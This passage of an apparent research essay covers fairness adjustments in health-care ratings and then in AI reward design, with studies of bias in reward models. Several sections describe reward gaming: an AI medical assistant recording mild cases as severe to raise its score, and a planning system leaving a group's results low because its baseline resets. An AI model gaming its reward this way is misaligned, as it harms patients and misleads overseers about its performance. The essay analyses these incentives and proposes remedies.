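Preference is the more disputed of the two excuses. Zhang and Coyte report the objection that circumstances often shape what people want. A patient may refuse surgery because relatives had bad experiences at the same hospital, and adjusting for the refusal would then hide the effect of those experiences. Preferences are also hard to measure. In data from China, Zhang and Coyte treated supplementary insurance and recent check-ups as signs that people wanted more care, but both may also depend on what people can afford.

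Epidemiologists call a covariate "allowable" if they consider the differences it causes fair, and they adjust for it. *Evaluating Effects of Multilevel Interventions on Disparity in Health and Healthcare Decisions* cites work by Jackson to show that the choice of covariates helps define a disparity. It gives the example of blood pressure, which is more likely to be under control in younger adults. Black study participants are often younger than white ones, so comparing people of the same age keeps this advantage from hiding the barriers that Black patients face. In this case, adjustment makes an injustice easier to see. *Variation in Opioid Agonist Dosing in Clinical Trials by Race and Ethnicity* calls the choice of covariates "a value judgment" and compares doses using two different sets.

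Business necessity, another criterion in American discrimination law, can justify a practice that disadvantages one group more than another. Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models*, imagine a bank that wants to consider salary when it lends, although salary is correlated with gender. The bank might argue that without salary its decisions would be so bad that it would stop lending, but it would need data to show this. In a harder case, a state government prefers budget analysts from prestigious universities because their graduates have done best in the past, and this preference disproportionately excludes Black applicants.

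This criterion puts the decision-maker's needs first. If an employer underpaid a woman because of her gender, her low salary is unjust, but it still makes a loan harder to repay. A bank could therefore have a strong case for using salary, even though doing so would add to the effects of the underpayment.

### Two measures of unfairness that can disagree

People who agree on which causes are legitimate may still disagree about how unfair a situation is. Fleurbaey and Schokkaert (2009) set out two ideals in *Unfair inequalities in health and health care*. Under the reward principle, a measure of unfairness should ignore differences that people are responsible for. Under the compensation principle, the measure should be zero only if people who make the same effort have the same outcome.

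Write f(C, E) for the outcome of a person with circumstances C and effort E. Fleurbaey and Schokkaert propose two measures:

direct unfairness = inequality in f(C, E\*), with everyone's effort set to a reference level E\*

fairness gap = inequality in f(C, E) − f(C\*, E), where C\* is a reference set of circumstances

Suppose, for now, that patients are responsible for keeping their follow-up appointments. A hospital starts visiting poor patients who miss theirs, and pays for the visits by shortening poor patients' appointments at the clinic. The recovery scores are invented:

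| | Patients who miss appointments | Patients who keep appointments |
|---|---|---|
| Other patients | 60 | 80 |
| Poor patients before the change | 50 | 70 |
| Poor patients after the change | 60 | 65 |

Four in five poor patients keep their appointments. For simplicity, this example measures inequality by poor patients' average shortfall. Before the hospital's change, poor patients are 10 points behind whether or not they keep their appointments, so direct unfairness and the fairness gap are both 10. After the change, direct unfairness falls to zero if we set everyone's effort at missing appointments, but the fairness gap, with other patients as the reference, rises to 12, because poor patients who miss appointments have no shortfall and those who keep them have a shortfall of 15.

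The reference matters too, since setting everyone's effort at keeping appointments would give a direct unfairness of 15.

Direct unfairness violates the compensation principle because it can be zero even when poor patients who keep their appointments recover less well. The fairness gap violates the reward principle because it would shrink if more poor patients missed their appointments, which we assumed was their own responsibility.

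The problem is not specific to these two measures. Suppose we wanted to give every poor patient the same number of extra points, so that patients who make the same effort end up with the same score. Before the change, 10 points would do it. Afterwards, patients who miss appointments need none and those who keep them need 15, so no single number works. In general, both ideals can hold only if the effects of circumstances and effort simply add up:

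f(C, E) = g(C) + h(E)

Being poor must then cost the same number of points whatever people do.

Schokkaert and Van de Voorde (2007), in *Direct versus indirect standardization in risk adjustment*, apply this result to health insurance, where C is how ill a member is and E is how efficient the insurer is. They want every insurer to receive the same payment for equally ill members, and no insurer to have a financial reason to avoid ill people. If an insurer is especially inefficient at caring for them, no payment can achieve both aims.

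A hospital that fails only its poor patients presents the same problem. If the regulator makes the same allowance for poor patients at every hospital, this hospital has a reason to avoid them, because they do worse there than the allowance assumes. A larger allowance would remove that reason but also excuse the hospital's failure.

The two measures can give quite different figures on real data. *Model-based Recursive Partitioning to Estimate Unfair Health Inequalities in the United Kingdom* (Brunori, Davillas and colleagues, 2022) applied both to the physical health of 18,016 adults. It counted sex, ethnicity, birthplace and parents' background as circumstances, and treated lifestyle as effort, ranked within types as Roemer proposes. The model explained about 10% of the variation in health. According to the fairness gap, 30–50% of this explained variation was unfair, depending on the reference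 group. Direct unfairness gave lower figures, up to about 30%. Equally plausible ways of measuring lifestyle changed the estimates by −28% to +23%.

Still, unfairness was substantial in every version. In the group with the worst average health, even people with the healthiest lifestyles had lower predicted health than people with the least healthy lifestyles in the best-off group.

### Why patients miss appointments

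The criteria can conflict even over a single variable. Treating missed appointments as the patient's responsibility was a simplification, because some patients have no transport and others stay away because of how the hospital treats them. Suppose poor patients miss 30 of every 100 follow-up appointments and other patients miss 12, for these reasons (the figures are again invented):

| Reason | Poor patients | Other patients | Gap | Is the patient responsible? | Can the hospital change it? |
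|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decided not to go | 6 | 4 | 2 | Yes | No |
| Forgot | 6 | 4 | 2 | Yes | Yes, with reminders |
| Had no transport | 12 | 2 | 10 | No | No |
| Found staff rude or letters confusing | 6 | 2 | 4 | No | Yes |
| All reasons | 30 | 12 | 18 | | |

If we ask what patients are responsible for, the first two reasons excuse 4 points of the gap and the other 14 are unfair. If we ask what the hospital can change, deciding not to go and lack of transport excuse 12 points, and the hospital is accountable for the other 6.

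The two criteria give opposite answers on transport and forgetting. Patients are not to blame for lacking transport, so that part of the gap is unfair, but the hospital did not cause it. Patients who forget are partly to blame, but a hospital that sends no reminders can hardly use their forgetfulness as an excuse. These answers are compatible because one criterion judges whether the gap is fair and the other judges whether the hospital should answer for it, but using one score for both judgments creates a problem for a regulator.

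The Institute of Medicine's definition leaves 16 of the 18 points, because only the decision not to go looks like a preference. Roemer's ranking leaves all 18, because a poor patient who keeps a typical number of appointments for that group has tried as hard as a typical patient in the other group. If the clinic wanted to double-book patients who had missed appointments before, business necessity would require it to show that it couldn't run properly otherwise. Even then, double-booking would penalise patients for having no transport.

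The answer about transport could also change. A hospital cannot run a bus service, but it could pay for taxis or hold some appointments by phone. If the regulator expects this, the hospital is accountable for 16 of the 18 points. The Consumer-Purchaser Alliance used similar reasoning about readmissions. A safety-net hospital could reasonably reply that it cannot afford taxis.

Hospital records often show only that a patient missed an appointment, not why, so adjusting readmission rates for missed appointments would excuse all four causes, including rude staff. The National Quality Forum's guideline that adjustment factors be present when care begins would rule this out, since follow-up comes after discharge. But it would not rule out adjusting for appointments missed before admission, which may have the same mixture of causes.

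### How a regulator could decide

Roemer intends the theory to reflect a society's own views about responsibility. Fleurbaey and Schokkaert leave the choice to political decision-makers, as Brunori and colleagues note. Chockler and Halpern describe a procedure for making this choice, using the example of a bank that wants approval for its lending software.

The regulator starts with a list of sensitive variables, such as gender and religion, usually taken from the law. It then adds anything that causes them, such as parents' religion. The bank can ask the regulator to allow other variables that are correlated with these, but must first show that using them is a business necessity. The bank must also disclose every input and how it calculates each one. The software is fair if changing an applicant's sensitive variables, while holding the allowed ones fixed, never changes the decision.

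The regulator also checks whether the remaining variables act as proxies. For each sensitive variable X, allowed variables A and disallowed variables Y, it requires

|P(X | A) − P(X | A, Y)| ÷ standard deviation of X < ε

where ε is a tolerance that the regulator sets. In other words, once we know someone's salary, the disallowed variables should reveal almost nothing more about, say, gender. The regulator has to check variables in combination. Pet ownership might be equally common among men and women but go with high salaries only among men, in which case pet ownership and salary together reveal more about gender than salary alone.

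Checking the calculations also matters, because a bank could hide gender in the last digit of a salary, recording 87,320 for a man and 87,321 for a woman.

Allowing another variable can make the test harder to pass, as one of Chockler and Halpern's examples shows. A bank approves anyone who has a high salary or low impulsivity. In this imaginary population, every man has a high salary and high impulsivity, and every woman has a low salary and low impulsivity, so everyone gets a loan and the system passes. The regulator then allows salary as a legitimate difference, so the test now keeps a woman's low salary fixed when it changes her gender. Her impulsivity becomes high and the bank refuses the loan, so the system fails the test even though it still approves every real applicant.

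Chockler and Halpern suggest that interested parties might help choose the allowed variables. They also expect legal challenges from groups that think an approved system discriminates against them. When someone complains, the regulator can disallow a variable and see how the decision changes.

Consultation can still favour those with the most at stake and the means to respond. Hospitals and other providers, for example, sent most of the comments on the National Quality Forum's draft. Patients who miss appointments because they have no transport are unlikely to respond, so a regulator would have to seek them out.

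Asking people why they did something can be intrusive. The philosophers Elizabeth Anderson and Norm Daniels object that testing people's responsibility is demeaning. In response, Roemer proposes collecting private details from a small random sample and then, if privacy matters enough, choosing a policy that treats all patients with the same illness alike. To learn about missed appointments, a regulator could interview a few hundred patients, preferably without hospital staff present. Some might not admit that they forgot or decided not to go. But the regulator would have a rough estimate of how much each reason contributes, and patients would not have to justify themselves to get care.

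## When does conditioning a reward change what an AI system learns to do?

Adjusting hospital ratings for patients' poverty changes which hospitals look good because some hospitals treat more poor patients than others. In AI training, developers mostly compare a system's possible answers to the same request. An adjustment that depends only on who is asking changes the reward for every answer by the same amount, so the system learns the same thing with or without it. The adjustment matters when it changes how the answers compare, or when the reward involves a threshold or a limited budget.

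### When an allowance changes nothing

Suppose two possible answers to a pupil's question earn rewards of 8 and 5. If developers subtract 4 because the pupil comes from a poor area, the rewards become 4 and 1, and the first answer still earns 3 more.

In general, write x for the prompt and whatever the system knows about the person, y for an answer, and r(x, y) for its reward. The system's policy π(y | x) gives the probability of each answer. Training adjusts the system's parameters in the direction that raises the expected reward, called the policy gradient:

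policy gradient = E[ r(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x) ]

The symbol ∇ stands for the rate of change as the parameters move. Subtracting a baseline b(x) from the reward subtracts this extra term for each x:

E[ b(x) ∇ log π(y | x) ] = b(x) Σ π(y | x) × ∇π(y | x) ÷ π(y | x) = b(x) ∇ Σ π(y | x) = b(x) ∇1 = 0

Subtracting a baseline from the reward leaves the expected update unchanged, because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1 whatever the parameters are. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this proof and explains that developers subtract baselines to make the update less noisy. The baseline can be any function of the prompt, or even random. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) requires only that, once the prompt is known, the baseline is independent of the answer being scored.

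A group baseline can hide a gap without weakening the incentive to close it. Suppose a system's answers average 80 for better-off pupils and 60 for poor ones. Subtracting each group's own average makes both averages zero, so a developer looking at a chart of average scores would see no gap. But a better answer to a poor pupil still raises the reward by as much as before.

### Why preference data cannot compare groups

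The same cancellation happens when developers fit a reward model to human preferences. The probability that people prefer one answer depends only on the difference between two rewards, so adding f(x) to both leaves it unchanged. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) calls two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by such a term, and shows that they also lead to the same best policy. In its setting, developers penalise the system for moving away from an original policy π₀, and the best policy is

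π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) ÷ β) ÷ N(x)

Here β sets the strength of the penalty, and N(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding f(x) to the reward multiplies both the exponential and N(x) by exp(f(x) ÷ β), so that factor cancels.

Suppose a reward model trained on pairwise choices gives answers for men an average score of 7 and answers for women an average score of 5. This gap does not show that women get worse answers, because a model that added 2 points to every answer for a woman would fit the choices equally well. To compare the groups, developers need other evidence, such as ratings on a common scale or data on what happened to the users.

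The fairness conditions that Choi and colleagues propose avoid this problem because they compare the accuracy of rankings, not the size of rewards. But a reward model could satisfy them by correctly ranking two bad answers for women and two good answers for men.

### When the best answer depends on the group

An allowance does not cancel if it changes how answers compare with one another. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) used a prompt in which someone applying for a specialist job in Denver asks what salary to request and wants only a dollar figure. Suppose developers reward such advice for matching what similar applicants earn:

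reward = −(recommended salary − typical salary of similar applicants)²

If equally qualified men typically earn $100,000 and women $94,000, and there are equal numbers of each, a system that ignores gender does best by recommending that everyone ask for $97,000. If the reward is based on what "similar" workers earn, and "similar" includes gender, the best recommendation for a woman falls to $94,000, so the system learns to advise women to ask for less because they are paid less.

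Current language models give different negotiation advice for male and female candidates with the same qualifications. Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, sent models 86,000 queries about job negotiations, varying the candidate's gender but not the qualifications. In the larger of two experiments, only names and pronouns indicated gender. All four models recommended higher salaries for men. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the widest gap, at $15,915, and Llama 3.3 70B the narrowest, at $1,594.

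When suggesting what to negotiate, the models also gave remote work and parental leave higher priority for women, and company shares and relocation assistance higher priority for men. These differences closely followed 500 American adults' ratings of which benefits suit a caregiver and which suit a breadwinner.

The prompts included no information about family or preferences, so they gave no individual reason to treat the candidates differently. But Born and colleagues tested finished models, so their results cannot show whether the difference came from a reward or from the models' training text.

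### When training rescales rewards

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, has the system answer each prompt several times. The "group" in its name is this batch of answers, not a social group. GRPO scores each answer as

(reward − average reward in the batch) ÷ standard deviation of rewards in the batch

Subtracting the average reward is harmless. The average includes the reward for the answer being scored, but the only expected effect is to shrink the update, by an eighth in a batch of eight. Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much weight each prompt gets. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls this a difficulty bias and proposes a version of GRPO without the division.

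Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculate the effect when each answer is simply right or wrong. If k of G answers are right, the standard deviation is √(k(G − k)) ÷ G. The size of the update is proportional to this number with the division and to its square without. For a batch of eight:

| Right answers | Weight with division | Weight without division |
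|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 or 7 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a system answers group A's questions correctly four times in eight and group B's only once in eight. Without dividing rewards by their standard deviation on each question, a question from B has 44% as much weight as one from A. Dividing raises that to 66%, which helps B. But it would give the same boost to a group whose questions the system nearly always gets right. Dai, Dai and colleagues (2025) worry about that case in *EQPO*, because in medical data the prompts with little disagreement tend to be easy ones about well-represented patients.

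Neither version learns from a batch in which every answer is wrong. At a success rate of 5%, that is about two-thirds of batches of eight.

A prompt's weight affects what the system learns because one system with limited capacity and training time has to answer everyone, but it does not change which answer to that prompt earns the most. If developers also penalise the system for moving away from its original policy, rescaling the rewards matters even for a single prompt, because doubling them has the same effect on the best policy as halving β, the strength of the penalty.

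Rescaling can help a badly served group. Dai and colleagues divide each group's training signal by the square root of its size times its average reward, so small or low-scoring groups count for more. If one group is a hundred times larger than another and their rewards are similar, the smaller group's share of the training signal rises from about 1% to 9%. In one medical model, the largest gap between patient groups in F1, a measure of diagnostic accuracy, was 42.7% smaller with this method than with GRPO.

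In *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026) instead score each answer against the average and standard deviation of past rewards for people with similar preferences. Given four films to choose from, their system correctly predicted a user's next film 65.77% of the time, compared with 63.79% under GRPO.

*From Correctness to Preference* (2026) attributes the error of pooling different users to using the wrong average and the wrong standard deviation. The baseline proof implies that the wrong average only adds noise, while the wrong standard deviation changes whose preferences count most. But correcting the standard deviation could backfire if one group's rewards vary little because the evaluator cannot tell good answers from bad ones for that group. Dividing by that small standard deviation would amplify the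 evaluator's mistakes.

### When groups compete for help

This example and its figures are invented. A tutoring system has ten hours of extra help to divide between two groups of equal size, A and B. Everyone scores their group's average on a test, which is 80 points for A and 60 for B. Each hour of help raises A's average by two points or B's by one. A common baseline sets the expected score at 70 for everyone, while a group-adjusted baseline sets it at 80 for A and 60 for B.

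| Use of the ten hours | Result (A, B) | Average score, either baseline | Points below common baseline | Points below own group's baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All for A | 100, 60 | +10 | 10 | 0 |
| Half each | 90, 65 | +7.5 | 5 | 0 |
| All for B | 80, 70 | +5 | 0 | 0 |
| Unused | 80, 60 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

If the system's reward is the average score, the baseline makes no difference. The system gives every hour to A either way, because A gains more per hour.

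Now suppose the reward penalises points below the baseline:

penalty = max(0, baseline − result)

With the common baseline, the system gives every hour to B. With the group-adjusted baseline, all four choices have a penalty of zero, so the system has no incentive to help B. If helping reduces its reward even slightly, its best choice is to leave the hours unused.

Adding a little credit for average performance makes this worse. Suppose the reward is a tenth of the average score, minus the penalty. Under the common baseline, helping only B is still better, with a reward of 0.5 compared with −9 for helping only A. Under the group-adjusted baseline, the reward is 1 for helping only A and 0.5 for helping only B, so the system gives everything to A and the gap grows from 20 points to 40.

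The baseline no longer cancels out here because the system subtracts it before applying the cut-off at zero. Awarding a fixed number of places to the people furthest below their expected result has the same problem. However, the group-adjusted reward still penalises the system if B's results fall below 60.

*A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a system can learn to deny a group resources even without access to the group label, because other inputs and the rewards carry information about group membership.

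Removing the gap between groups from a forecast can also cut off help when that help depends on a threshold. Suppose a tutor helps pupils whose predicted chance of success is below 60%, and the true averages are 75% for group A and 55% for group B. If developers force both groups' average predictions to 65%, a typical pupil in group B no longer gets help.

Hounzinhin, Ratnani and El Akri (2026), in *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It*, calculate the least that such a correction must add to the squared prediction error, compared with the best predictor that does not see the group:

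minimum added error = p₀p₁Δ² ÷ R²

Here p₀ and p₁ are the groups' shares of the population, Δ is the predicted gap, and R² is the share of the variation in group membership that the inputs explain. With equal groups, a gap of 0.1 and an R² of 0.25, the minimum is 0.01. On data from the learning platform Eedi, a correction that removed nearly all of the predicted gap added about 0.021. The correction overestimates one group and underestimates the other, so it systematically moves help away from pupils who are behind, even though the added amount looks small.

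They also simulated a tutor that decides how much help to give. When the goal was the highest average knowledge, the tutor neglected the group that learned less from each unit of help, and in the most extreme setting it stopped helping that group altogether. When the goal was to narrow the knowledge gap, the tutor did so partly by letting the group ahead lose ground. Setting a minimum for each group's knowledge prevented this but required 9–14% more help. Simply giving extra help to the group that was behind worked about as well or better. No real students took part, and the results depend on how the simulator assumes people learn.

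### When the baseline follows the system's own record

Suppose a system is rewarded for how far group B's result exceeds a baseline. It plans ahead, valuing each future round at 90% of the one before. It can raise B's result from 60 to 65, but it loses one point of reward per round by doing so, or 10 in total. If the baseline stays at 60, the system gains 5 points every round, worth 50 in total. If developers reset the baseline to B's latest result after every round, the system gains 5 points only once, so it does better by leaving B at 60.

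Wang and colleagues also calculate averages from past results, but these do not by themselves create this incentive, because each training update treats the past average as fixed and rewards only the current answer. The incentive arises when a system's reward covers several rounds, so that improving now makes later rewards harder to earn. Developers can also mislead themselves if they compare versions of a system by scoring each against its own record, because a consistently bad version would average zero, just like a consistently good one.

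### When the system can change the covariate

The baseline proof fails if the system's answer affects the baseline. *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Action-Dependent Baselines* (2017) notes that such a baseline can't be moved outside the sum over answers. The extra term becomes

E[ b(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x) ] = ∇ Σ π(y | x) b(x, y)

When a system's actions can change the expected result that training subtracts from its reward, the system usually learns to lower that expected result. Suppose an AI medical assistant records how ill each patient is, and its score is the patient's recovery minus the expected recovery, which is 90 for mild cases and 70 for severe ones. Recording a mild case as severe raises the score by 20 points without helping the patient. English schools had a similar incentive to label pupils as having special needs when the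 label lowered those pupils' expected results.

One remedy is to stop rewarding effects that travel through the covariate. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, apply the idea of path-specific effects to a system's own actions. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a good reward for it and a system could do harm by deliberately manipulating it. Write Z for the delicate part and ā for a default action. The system then chooses the action a that maximises

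U(a, Z(ā))

U is the total reward, calculated as if Z had developed as it would have under the default action, so it includes only the action's effects along paths that don't go through Z. For the medical assistant, developers could use a nurse's assessment, made before the assistant saw the patient, to calculate the expected recovery.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate path-specific objectives with an agent that has to fetch an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point. The short route earns 10, but someone is standing in the way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short route. An agent with a path-specific objective evaluates its plans as if the person stayed put, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long route. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent notices and takes the short route.

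In a simulation of content recommendation, the method slowed changes in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy. It could not stop them, because the simulated users came to like whatever they saw, even when the recommendations were random. The method removes the reason to manipulate Z, but harmful side effects can remain. When the system acts over several steps, experiments alone usually can't reveal the path-specific effect, so developers need a simulator or further assumptions.

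Removing the incentive to change Z also removes the incentive to improve it. If developers treat pupils' motivation as delicate, an AI tutor no longer gains by manipulating that motivation, but it also gets no reward when encouraging pupils improves their results.

### How fair labels can produce an unfair reward

A learned reward can also contain a gap that is missing from the data. Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022), in *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*, measure this as

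introduced gap = |gap in predictions| − |gap in labels|

Suppose 80% of male job applicants studied mathematics and 20% studied statistics, and the reverse is true for women. Mathematicians pass a hiring test 51% of the time and statisticians 49%, so men's pass rate is only 1.2 points higher than women's. A model that predicts probabilities reproduces that gap. A model that must answer yes or no is right most often if it passes every mathematician and fails every statistician, which produces a gap of 60 points.

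Ashurst and colleagues use causal diagrams to work out when the best predictor can introduce a gap between groups. For some loss function, it may do so if at least one useful input is statistically connected to the group. Under losses that reward predicting the average outcome, such as squared error, it can do so only if, in addition, the group is not an input and knowing the group helps to predict the outcome.

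In one example, men and women do equally well on a music course. A model predicts their final results from an early test that every talented man passes but only 90% of equally talented women do. Without gender as an input, the best predictor under squared error gives women a chance of success that is, on average, 4 percentage points lower than men's. With gender as an input, the model can correct for the biased test, and the average gap disappears. The predicted chance of success rises from about 10% to 14% for women who failed the early test and falls from 90.5% to 90.3% for women who passed it.

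Adding the group as an input does not correct unfair labels. Suppose reviewers value mathematics and statistics degrees equally at 5 points, but add a point for men and subtract one for women. With the same shares of men and women as before, a model that sees only the degree predicts 5.6 for mathematics and 4.4 for statistics. The gender gap shrinks from 2 points in the reviewers' scores to 0.72 in the predictions, but all of the remaining gap comes from the model's use of the degree, which had no effect on the reviewers' scores. Anyone who checked only for a direct effect of gender would miss it. A reward model trained on these scores could teach a CV-writing assistant to play down a statistics degree.

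If the model also takes gender as an input, it predicts 6 for men and 4 for women and reproduces the reviewers' bias in full. Developers could include gender when they fit the model, so that the degree does not stand in for it, and then leave out gender's contribution when they calculate rewards. Both degrees would then score 5. The discharge example used the same method to keep poverty from distorting the effect of housing.

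### A reward weighted by protected variables

*Integrating Fairness and Explainability in a Multiple Instance Reinforcement Learning System* (Hinkenhuis, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) describes a system that predicts which Open University students will fail or drop out. One part selects 20 items from a student's record, such as test results and clicks on course pages, and another predicts the outcome. A third part estimates the student's gender, age, home area and education from the predictor's internal values. The researchers raised a fairness setting from 0 to 1 with the aim of making these traits harder to infer.

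The setting had almost no effect. In one version, the gap in error rates between groups went from 0.134 to 0.136. None of the eight comparisons between the two extreme settings found a statistically significant change in this gap. The researchers suspect that the accuracy goal outweighed the fairness goal, or that the setting influenced the rest of the system too weakly.

As future work, they propose weighting the reward by protected variables:

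adjusted reward = reward ÷ P(behaviour | protected variables)

Suppose developers give more weight to correct predictions about students whose behaviour (study habits and test results) is rare in their income group. If half of better-off students study every day but only a tenth of poor students do, a correct prediction that normally earns 1 point would earn 2 for a better-off student who studies daily and 10 for a poor one. The most rewarding prediction for a given student would stay the same, but the system would have more reason to avoid mistakes about students who are unusual for their group. If developers calculated the weight from the items the system selects, the system could also raise its reward by selecting unusual ones.

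The derivation of the formula wrongly replaces a ratio of two sums with a sum of ratios. For example, (2 + 6) ÷ (1 + 2) is about 2.7, while 2 ÷ 1 + 6 ÷ 2 is 5.

The causal account behind the formula also gives little reason to use it. Hinkenhuis and colleagues describe protected variables as affecting students' chances of passing only through their study habits and test results. If that is right, these variables do not confound the relation between behaviour and passing, so the ratio the formula is meant to calculate is exactly 1 and the reward needs no adjustment.

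## What do current reward models and AI evaluators respond to?

Developers rarely give a reward model a label for the user's race or gender. But names, pronouns, dialect and details of a person's life often reveal race or gender, so either can still affect the score without a label.

Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, gave nine language models the same reasoning problems in mainstream American English and in African American English, then trained a simple classifier to identify the dialect from the models' internal values. The classifier was right at least 99% of the time, and at least 86% of the time when Yang split the text into single characters instead of the models' usual word fragments. Developers build reward models from language models, so reward models probably register dialect too. To test whether a group affects the score, researchers change only the group.

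### The same answer under two prompts

Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, ran such a test on the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2. They used 1,737 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a person was Black or white, or female or male. This difference should have been irrelevant to every request, such as one for cooking instructions. A small language model wrote 16 answers to each prompt. The researchers kept the answers that contained no words for race or gender and scored each one under both versions of its prompt.

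The identical answer scored higher under the white prompt in 69.0% of the comparisons by race, and higher under the male prompt in 73.8% of the comparisons by gender. The size of the advantage depended on which prompt the answer had been written for:

| | Answers written for the white or male prompt | Answers written for the Black or female prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage of the white prompt | 0.331 | 0.153 |
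| Advantage of the male prompt | 0.379 | 0.088 |

The average advantage is about 0.24 points for both race and gender. A constant advantage would cancel in training, but the difference between the columns does not, because it changes how answers to the same prompt compare. Changing the prompt from Black to white moves the comparison by 0.18 points towards answers written for the white prompt. For gender, the shift is 0.29 points. By the logistic formula for preferences, these shifts would turn an even choice into a preference of about 54% for race and 57% for gender. Training can apply this small bias many thousands of times.

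Demir and colleagues then used this reward model to train the small language model, which had been fine-tuned on 10,000 prompts that mentioned no people. After 1,000 steps of ordinary GRPO training, its answers earned higher rewards but depended more on race and gender. The gap between groups grew in yes-or-no decisions such as whether to approve a loan. Three AI judges also gave the model's open-ended answers lower marks for consistent advice, consistent tone, assuming equal ability, and avoiding irrelevant comments about race or gender. The judges agreed only moderately more than chance, so individual marks are unreliable, but the researchers averaged over many answers.

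BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias, missed the deterioration. By that test, the trained model was less biased than before.

### Dialect

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They used rules to rewrite the prompts and answers in African American English. Every reward model then picked the better answer less often, by 4 percentage points on average and 7 at most. One prompt was a request for a partner's iPhone PIN. One model scored a refusal above an answer that gave a PIN when the text was in mainstream English, but below it after the rewriting.

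All 17 models also gave higher scores to mainstream English replies when the prompt was in African American English. This may not be a fault, because Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English found a chatbot that used their dialect less trustworthy than one that used mainstream English. The loss of accuracy is harder to defend, because people want the better answer whichever dialect it is in.

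Some of the effect may come from the rewriting, since rules can produce sentences nobody would say. When Mire and colleagues used real tweets and transcribed speech with human translations, nine of the reward models gave African American English higher scores and six gave it lower ones. But these texts had no prompts, which makes them unusual input for a reward model, so neither test is conclusive.

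Yang gave ten reward models the same problems in two dialects, with the same correct answer for both versions. Eight models scored the two versions significantly differently. On average, scores were higher for mainstream English on algorithm problems and for African American English on logic and planning. Because Yang scored only the correct answer to each problem, the test can't show whether dialect shifts every answer's score equally, which would cancel out in training, or changes which answer scores highest. The accuracy test by Mire and colleagues is better evidence of what a system would learn.

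When scored alone, words found only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna", earned higher rewards than words found only in the mainstream texts, so a list of penalised words would not reveal the bias.

### Pictures of people at work

Some reward models score images. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, examined what happens when developers use them to improve a picture. They began with images of people of different races and genders, all generated from neutral prompts such as "a photo of a doctor". They then adjusted the random noise from which the generator starts, step by step, to raise the reward. The share of non-White subjects who looked White afterwards, according to a classifier, was:

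| Reward model | Non-White subjects classified as White afterwards |
|---|---|
| HPS | 89.2% |
| ImageReward | 76.1% |
| CLIP | 36.2% |

White subjects overwhelmingly stayed White. The classifier and HPS were both based on CLIP, so shared errors may have inflated some of these figures. With another reward model, PickScore, the share of images flagged as "not safe for work" rose by 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 for male subjects.

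The researchers also scored sets of images that differed mainly in the subject's race and gender. When a prompt named an occupation, faces tended to score higher if they matched the gender of most workers in that job in the United States. The only exceptions favored men, whose faces also scored higher in many jobs where most workers are women.

These reward models were meant to judge how good a picture is, but their scores also reflect who usually does the job shown. Predicting that a mechanic is a man may be accurate. But if a picture of a female mechanic gets a lower reward, the prediction has become a norm, as it does when a local growth chart is used to judge stunted children.

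### Marking and salary advice

*Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* tested language models as markers as well as advisers. Users stated their sex, answered a multiple-choice question and asked whether their answer was right. Wherever the results for men and women differed significantly, the models accepted women's answers more often, including wrong ones. This amounts to an unintended lower standard for women, and it disadvantages those who are trying to learn because they hear about fewer of their mistakes.

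In the salary test, the models often advised women to ask for substantially less than men. They also tended to suggest more to "expatriates" and less to "refugees" applying for the same job. Across sex, ethnicity and migrant status, 111 of 400 comparisons showed a significant difference. When the researchers asked models to answer exam questions while playing people from these groups, only two of 720 comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Someone who checked only the exam results could have concluded that the models were fair.

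Salary is only one part of the advice. When Born and colleagues asked models for open-ended help with a job negotiation, 80% of the mentions of childcare support were in advice to women, and 89% of the mentions of client engagement were in advice to men. All four models in their larger experiment also suggested a wider salary range to men.

### Adjusting for length and style

Some AI evaluators already adjust for covariates openly, but the covariates describe the answer instead of the person. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Voters tend to favour long answers with plenty of formatting, so a company could raise its chatbot's rank by padding. In 2024 the leaderboard introduced "style control", which adds style to the model that turns votes into ratings:

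log odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + γ × difference in length + similar terms for headings, lists and bold type

AlpacaEval, a leaderboard that uses a language model as the judge, makes a similar correction for length.

Each chatbot has its own strength term, so γ is estimated by comparing votes on the same pair of chatbots as the difference in length between their answers varies. Hospital fixed effects work similarly. The adjustment removes the advantage a chatbot gets from the extra votes that longer answers usually win.

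Suppose chatbot A beats chatbot B in 60% of votes, and the length term accounts for its whole lead, so the two tie under style control. The tie is fair if A's extra words are filler, but if they are the worked steps that a beginner needs, the adjustment removes part of what made A better. The votes could be identical in both cases.

Length is a mediator, like hand-washing in a hospital, because the chatbot produces it and it affects how people vote. The textbook rule is not to adjust for a mediator, but the leaderboard has a good reason to adjust for length, since some of the votes gained through length have nothing to do with usefulness. Ideally, the adjustment would remove only the effect of length itself and keep the effect of fuller explanations, but a single coefficient covers both.

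The coefficient is also an average over all voters. If people with little schooling benefit more than others from a long explanation, the adjustment gives too little credit to a chatbot that explains things well to them. This could happen even if the leaderboard uses no information about schooling.
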